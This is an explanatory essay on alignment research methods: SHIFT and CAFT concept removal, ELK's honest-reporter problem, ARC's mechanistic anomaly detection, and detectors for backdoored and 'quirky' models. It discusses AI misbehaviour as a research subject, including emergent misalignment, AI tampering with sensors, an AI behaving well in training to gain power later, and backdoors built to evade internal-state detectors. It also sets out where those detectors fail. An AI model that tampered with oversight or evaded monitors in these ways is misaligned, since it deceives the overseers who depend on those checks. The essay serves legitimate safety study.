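1. A program estimates how much the classifier's loss on the training biographies would change if each feature were zero. It uses gradients, because testing every feature separately would take too long.
2. A person examines the most important features and judges whether each is relevant to the task.
3. The researchers set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If they wish, they retrain the classifier on the same training data with those features still at zero.

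The first step produced 67 features. Marks and colleagues looked at the text that activated each one most strongly and at the words it made more or less probable. They judged 55 of the features irrelevant, mostly because those features concerned gender. For example, one feature made words associated with women more probable in biographies of women.

The table shows accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of male professors, female professors, male nurses and female nurses. The last column gives accuracy on profession for the group where it was lowest.

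| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| After removing 55 features | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| After removal and retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

For male nurses and female professors, an answer that is right about profession is wrong about gender, so the averages show how often the classifier followed each one on these inputs. The original classifier followed gender on about 76% of them. After removal and retraining, it followed profession on about 91%, compared with 94% for the classifier trained on balanced data. SHIFT matched that classifier's overall accuracy but left a slight dependence on gender.

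The retraining used the same biographies that had produced a gender classifier. With most of the gender information gone, profession was the main remaining property that fit the labels.

Marks and colleagues also used labels from the balanced set to choose the 55 features that contributed most to recognising gender. Removing these gave the same 88.5% accuracy on profession but only 62.9% in the worst group, so the human judgments were at least as useful as the labels. Removing 55 single units, chosen with the same labels, gave only 75.5% on profession.

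The experiment used a very small model and a rival concept that is easy to spot. The autoencoders also left 1% to 15% of the variation in the internal values unexplained, so a rival hidden in that remainder would go unnoticed.

### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT edits a classifier after it has learned to use the wrong concept. *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, which first appeared in 2025, instead removes the concept while a language model is learning a new task. This method, CAFT for short, starts with directions in the model's internal values that correspond to unwanted concepts. If h is the list of internal values and v is such a direction, with length 1, training replaces h with

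h − (h · v) × v

Here h · v measures how far h extends along v, so the subtraction removes the part of h along v. It also removes the part of the gradient along v, so training can't improve the model's output by changing h in that direction. After training, the developers run the model without the subtraction.

In the tomato example, deleting redness during training makes the slope for its weight zero. If both weights start at zero, the redness weight stays there and the ripeness weight rises to 1. When redness returns after training, it has no effect on the output, which is 1 for a ripe yellow tomato, compared with −0.8 after ordinary training.

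The researchers tried two ways of finding directions. One uses sparse autoencoders, and the other compares the model's internal values before and after ordinary fine-tuning to find the main directions in which they changed. In both cases, a person reads examples that score high on a direction and decides whether it represents something unwanted. Neither method needs task inputs on which the concepts disagree.

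They tested CAFT on two kinds of multiple-choice task in which every training example contained a misleading cue. In one, the model had to choose the pronoun that fitted a sentence grammatically, and in training the gender usually associated with a profession pointed to the same choice. In the other, each prompt contained two questions on different topics, such as sport and grammar, and the model had to answer one and ignore the other. The test set reversed the cue, so a model that relied on it would get almost everything wrong.

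Ordinary fine-tuning produced the wrong behaviour on the pronoun task and on most of the two-question tasks. CAFT raised accuracy from almost 0% to almost 100% on some of these tasks. It failed on a task that paired a question about subject–verb agreement with one about pronouns, because the researchers had trouble finding separate features for these two closely related concepts.

A third test concerned *emergent misalignment*, in which a model that has learned to write insecure code also starts to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. The researchers removed directions that were active on text about crime, violence or secrets. Both models still learned to write insecure code, but one gave harmful answers 18 times less often than after ordinary fine-tuning, and the other six times less often. Removing directions that people had picked as unwanted worked better than removing random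 directions or the most prominent ones. The abstract of *Steering Out-of-Distribution Generalization with Concept Ablation Fine-Tuning*, a 2026 conference paper, summarises the reduction as tenfold, with no loss of performance on the training distribution.

CAFT doesn't specify what the model should learn instead. It rules out one concept, and the model may then adopt another unwanted one that nobody has noticed. The model may also recover the forbidden concept from what is left of it. Suppose that the direction the researchers remove is 18 degrees away from the one that carries redness. About 31% of the redness signal then survives, which reduces its strength from 3 to 0.93, compared with 1 for ripeness. By the earlier formula, redness still supplies

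0.93² / (0.93² + 1²) ≈ 46%

of the output. A strong rival can therefore remain influential after a removal that looks almost complete.

It is also unclear why CAFT reduced emergent misalignment. Zero isn't necessarily neutral. If a model's usual value along a harmful direction is −2, setting it to zero pushes the model towards the harmful trait. This push may itself reduce how much of the trait the model learns, because it already supplies some of the trait during training and is removed afterwards.

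In a later discussion, one of the researchers described an experiment that separated the two effects. In one model, removing only the values worked almost as well as full CAFT. In the other, removing only the values did nothing, while removing only the gradient achieved most of the improvement. The same procedure can work for different reasons in different models, which makes its effect on a new model harder to predict.

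### Who supplies the labels for internal features?

SHIFT and CAFT both depend on people recognising what a feature represents, mainly from the inputs that activate it. It is therefore unclear whether SHIFT solved the hard version of the problem. SHIFT's autoencoders were trained on the Pile, a large collection of general text, and the researchers also used the Pile to interpret the features. A commenter on Marks's proposal pointed out that the Pile probably contains many passages about male nurses and female professors. If the researchers recognised the gender features because of such passages, they used disagreement inputs, though unlabelled ones.

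Marks replied that the training biographies alone would probably have been enough to interpret the features. A feature that is active only on words such as "she" and "her" looks like a gender feature even if every woman in the data is a nurse. The biographies couldn't rule out that the feature responds to female pronouns only when they refer to a nurse, but that would be a strange thing for a model to represent. Marks accepted that such alternatives could be harder to dismiss in larger models with subtler behaviour.

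This is a good answer about the interpretation step, but it doesn't explain where the separate features came from. Pythia-70M had also learned from the Pile, in which gender and profession vary separately. A model trained only on male professors and female nurses might never have formed separate features. SHIFT also used a person's knowledge that gender is irrelevant to the task, information that neither the biographies nor the network contained.

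The dependence on activating inputs is a more serious problem when the rival concept is human belief. Suppose one feature in a model represents "true" and another represents "true according to smart humans". Both are active on "Paris is in France" and inactive on "Paris is in Spain". They differ only on statements that smart humans get wrong, and the person inspecting the features doesn't know which statements those are. Marks therefore expects this step of SHIFT to fail completely at telling the human simulator from the direct translator. The inspector would have to decide which feature means "true", which is as hard as deciding which reporter is honest.

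Marks suggests two ways to tell such concepts apart. One is to interpret a feature by its role in the network's calculation, including which other features it affects and which affect it. A feature for human belief might depend on features about what people can see or usually get wrong, while a feature for truth might not. This is plausible, but these connections would be informative only if researchers could interpret the other features.

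The other approach is to look for cases where the rival needs an ingredient that is easy to recognise. If a reporter's answer about the diamond always depends on features about cameras, it is probably reporting what the cameras will show. It is also a warning sign if a model uses an estimate of how clever the questioner is to decide which answer to give, and not just how to phrase it. Researchers can notice either of these without finding a feature for truth.

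### Can two mechanisms be impossible to tell apart?

Even these signs would not help if no practical calculation could separate the two cases. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit led by Paul Christiano, looks for alignment methods that work even in the worst case. In late 2022, its *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* asked whether there is always an efficient way to tell which of two clearly different mechanisms produced a given output.

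Its main example is the Fermat test for prime numbers. The test checks a number n by choosing a random smaller number a and dividing aⁿ by n. If the remainder is a, n passes. For example, 7 passes with a = 2, because 2⁷ = 128 = 18 × 7 + 2. The number 9 fails with a = 2, because 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8. Primes always pass, and most other numbers fail for most choices of a.

A few numbers that aren't prime, the Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561, which is 3 × 11 × 17. If a prime p doesn't divide a, then aᵖ⁻¹ leaves a remainder of 1 on division by p. Since 560 is a multiple of 2, 10 and 16, a⁵⁶⁰ also leaves a remainder of 1 on division by any of 3, 11 and 17 that doesn't divide a. Multiplying by a shows that a⁵⁶¹ and a have the same remainder for that prime, and if the prime does divide a, both remainders are 0. The remainders therefore match for all three primes,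 and so for 561. A prime passes because it has no smaller factors, but 561 passes because 2, 10 and 16 all happen to divide 560.

Testing only random numbers could take a long time to tell the two mechanisms apart, because Carmichael numbers are rare. But suppose we search for a number above 100 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every a. No prime meets these conditions, so the search can return only Carmichael numbers, starting with 561. In the same way, a search for plans with a good predicted video could find camera tampering if protecting the diamond is hard enough.

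Better tests do separate the two cases. The Rabin–Miller test also checks smaller powers. When divided by 561, both 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ leave a remainder of 1, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67, so 67² also leaves 1. If 561 were prime, the only remainders whose squares leave 1 would be 1 and 560, so 561 isn't prime. The test shows this without finding the factors of 561.

However, someone who had only the Fermat test would have no obvious way to derive the better test, which mathematicians discovered much later. Similarly, gradient descent might find a predictor containing two mechanisms that nobody has found a way to separate. The Alignment Research Center essay reports no known pair of clearly different mechanisms that lacks an efficient test. It still gives, as a guess, only a 20% chance that a general principle of this kind is true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering. One reason for caution is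 that "clearly different mechanisms" has no precise definition, so it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample.

If the principle is false, training an honest reporter would fail even with a loss that rewards honesty, because no network of practical size could compute the honest answer. Interpretability would fail for the same reason. ARC's fallback options include sensors that are harder to fool than the task is to do, and sensors that a system can fool only on purpose.

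### Flagging outputs with an unusual cause

If developers can tell two mechanisms apart, they might not have to name either one. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* proposes collecting cases where the diamond really stayed in the vault, explaining why the predictor expects a diamond on camera in those cases, and checking whether the same explanation holds for each new plan.

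Normally, the predicted picture stays the same because light keeps reflecting from the same stable arrangement of atoms. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect copy between two video frames, the picture still looks the same, but this explanation no longer applies. The system would flag the plan even if nobody had anticipated the swap.

It matters a great deal whether the developers examine the reporter or the predictor. A reporter that simulates human judgment computes its answer about the fake diamond in the usual way, so examining it would reveal no anomaly. Similarly, a tomato sorter that has always relied on redness does nothing unusual when it misjudges a green tomato under a red lamp. The proposal avoids this problem by examining the predictor, where the real diamond and the fake lead to the same picture through different computations.

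A former ARC researcher doubts that anyone can draw the line between tampering and harmless novelty. Suppose a thief uses a swarm of tiny robots, which appear nowhere in the trusted cases, and the AI's own robots recover the diamond before it leaves the vault. The diamond is safe, but for an unusual reason, so the system might reject a successful defence. The system might also flag less exotic changes, such as a new type of drill. The researcher also notes that an AI that behaved well in training only as a way to gain power later could turn on its developers for that same, usual reason.

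One suggestion for telling honest plans from tampering plans relies on tampering being fragile. If someone deletes half the actions in an honest plan, the diamond may be stolen, but all the cameras will still agree. Doing the same to a tampering plan may leave one camera showing a diamond and another showing an empty pedestal. This test would give a false alarm when a thief is tampering with the cameras and the AI is protecting them, because deleting half of the AI's defence would also make the cameras disagree.

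### Detectors in practice

Researchers have begun to test simple detectors on models with known anomalies. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (2025), Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose trained models to answer correctly when a prompt named someone like "Alice" and to use a faulty rule when it named someone like "Bob". The detectors learned what was normal from easy Alice questions and then had to recognise Bob cases among hard questions with new names.

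The score is the chance that a detector rates a random Bob case as more unusual than a random Alice case, so guessing scores 0.5. With access to unlabelled test questions, the best detectors averaged 0.79 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.94 for Mistral 7B. On questions where the two rules give the same answer, they scored 0.81 and 0.93. Their measurements of the network's internals therefore contained information that was not in the answers.

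However, the detectors may have recognised the kind of name rather than the faulty rule. Adding more names to the experiment usually made detection harder, which suggests that detectors in the simpler version had partly relied on the names. Results varied a lot between tasks, and no detector worked for every model and task. Johnston and colleagues think such detectors may be useful where mistakes do little harm but aren't ready for high-stakes use.

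Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, make many small random changes to a network's weights and record how the loss changes on a new input and on a set of trusted ones. If the network processes a new photograph of an aeroplane the same way it processes trusted ones, weight changes that raise the loss on one should usually raise it on the other. If it answers "aeroplane" because an attacker has trained it to give that answer in response to a checkerboard pattern, the losses should change more independently.

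Such a planted response to a trigger is called a *backdoor*. On a standard set of backdoor tests for image classifiers, the method scored 0.93 on a measure of defence where 1 is best, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. It also worked on language models that attackers had trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that examine internal values directly. Early results suggest it can also recognise some other unusual inputs.

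Keenan and colleagues explain the success this way: a backdoor must not disturb ordinary answers, so it relies mostly on weight changes that have little effect on trusted inputs. But the network uses a rival concept such as redness for every trusted input. Good results on backdoors are therefore weak evidence that the method would expose a rival concept the network had used throughout training.

### The work in 2025 and 2026

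Two large interpretability teams have moved away from trying to explain whole networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, from December 2025, announces Google DeepMind's move to problems where the team can measure progress directly. A year later, Lindsey reported a similar shift at Anthropic. That team now focuses on catching misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't mention in its written reasoning, and on finding the causes of bad behaviour after it happens. One reason is that newer models can solve more problems without writing down how, so reading their text may reveal less.

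The Alignment Research Center (ARC) still hopes for full explanations of networks but has turned to a more measurable goal. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) describes that goal as estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as by running it on random inputs. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million. Someone who knows this structure can estimate the three probabilities with about three million samples in total, then multiply them to get 10⁻¹⁸. Random testing would need about 10¹⁸ samples to see a single case. Such estimates could reveal how a model behaves on inputs where the concepts disagree, even if those inputs are too rare to appear in any test.

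So far the method works for much simpler networks. *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (Hilton, 2026) reports that ARC can estimate the average output of certain wide networks with random weights more accurately than sampling, without running the networks. Hilton compares this to part of the base case in a proof by induction. The next step is to follow how training adds structure to the weights, which should be much harder.

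According to the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), nobody has turned anomaly detection into a precise mathematical conjecture, and the idea is "mostly on the back burner" while the group works on explaining why models get a low loss at all.

*Returning to ARC* gives the group about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI surpasses its researchers. It says good explanations of neural networks very likely exist, but finding them is less likely than not to be practical. If ARC finds them, developers might be able to define a loss that depends on what causes a model's outputs, though ARC has done little recent work on this. Two models could then give identical answers but receive different losses, so the first premise of the argument from equal loss would no longer hold.
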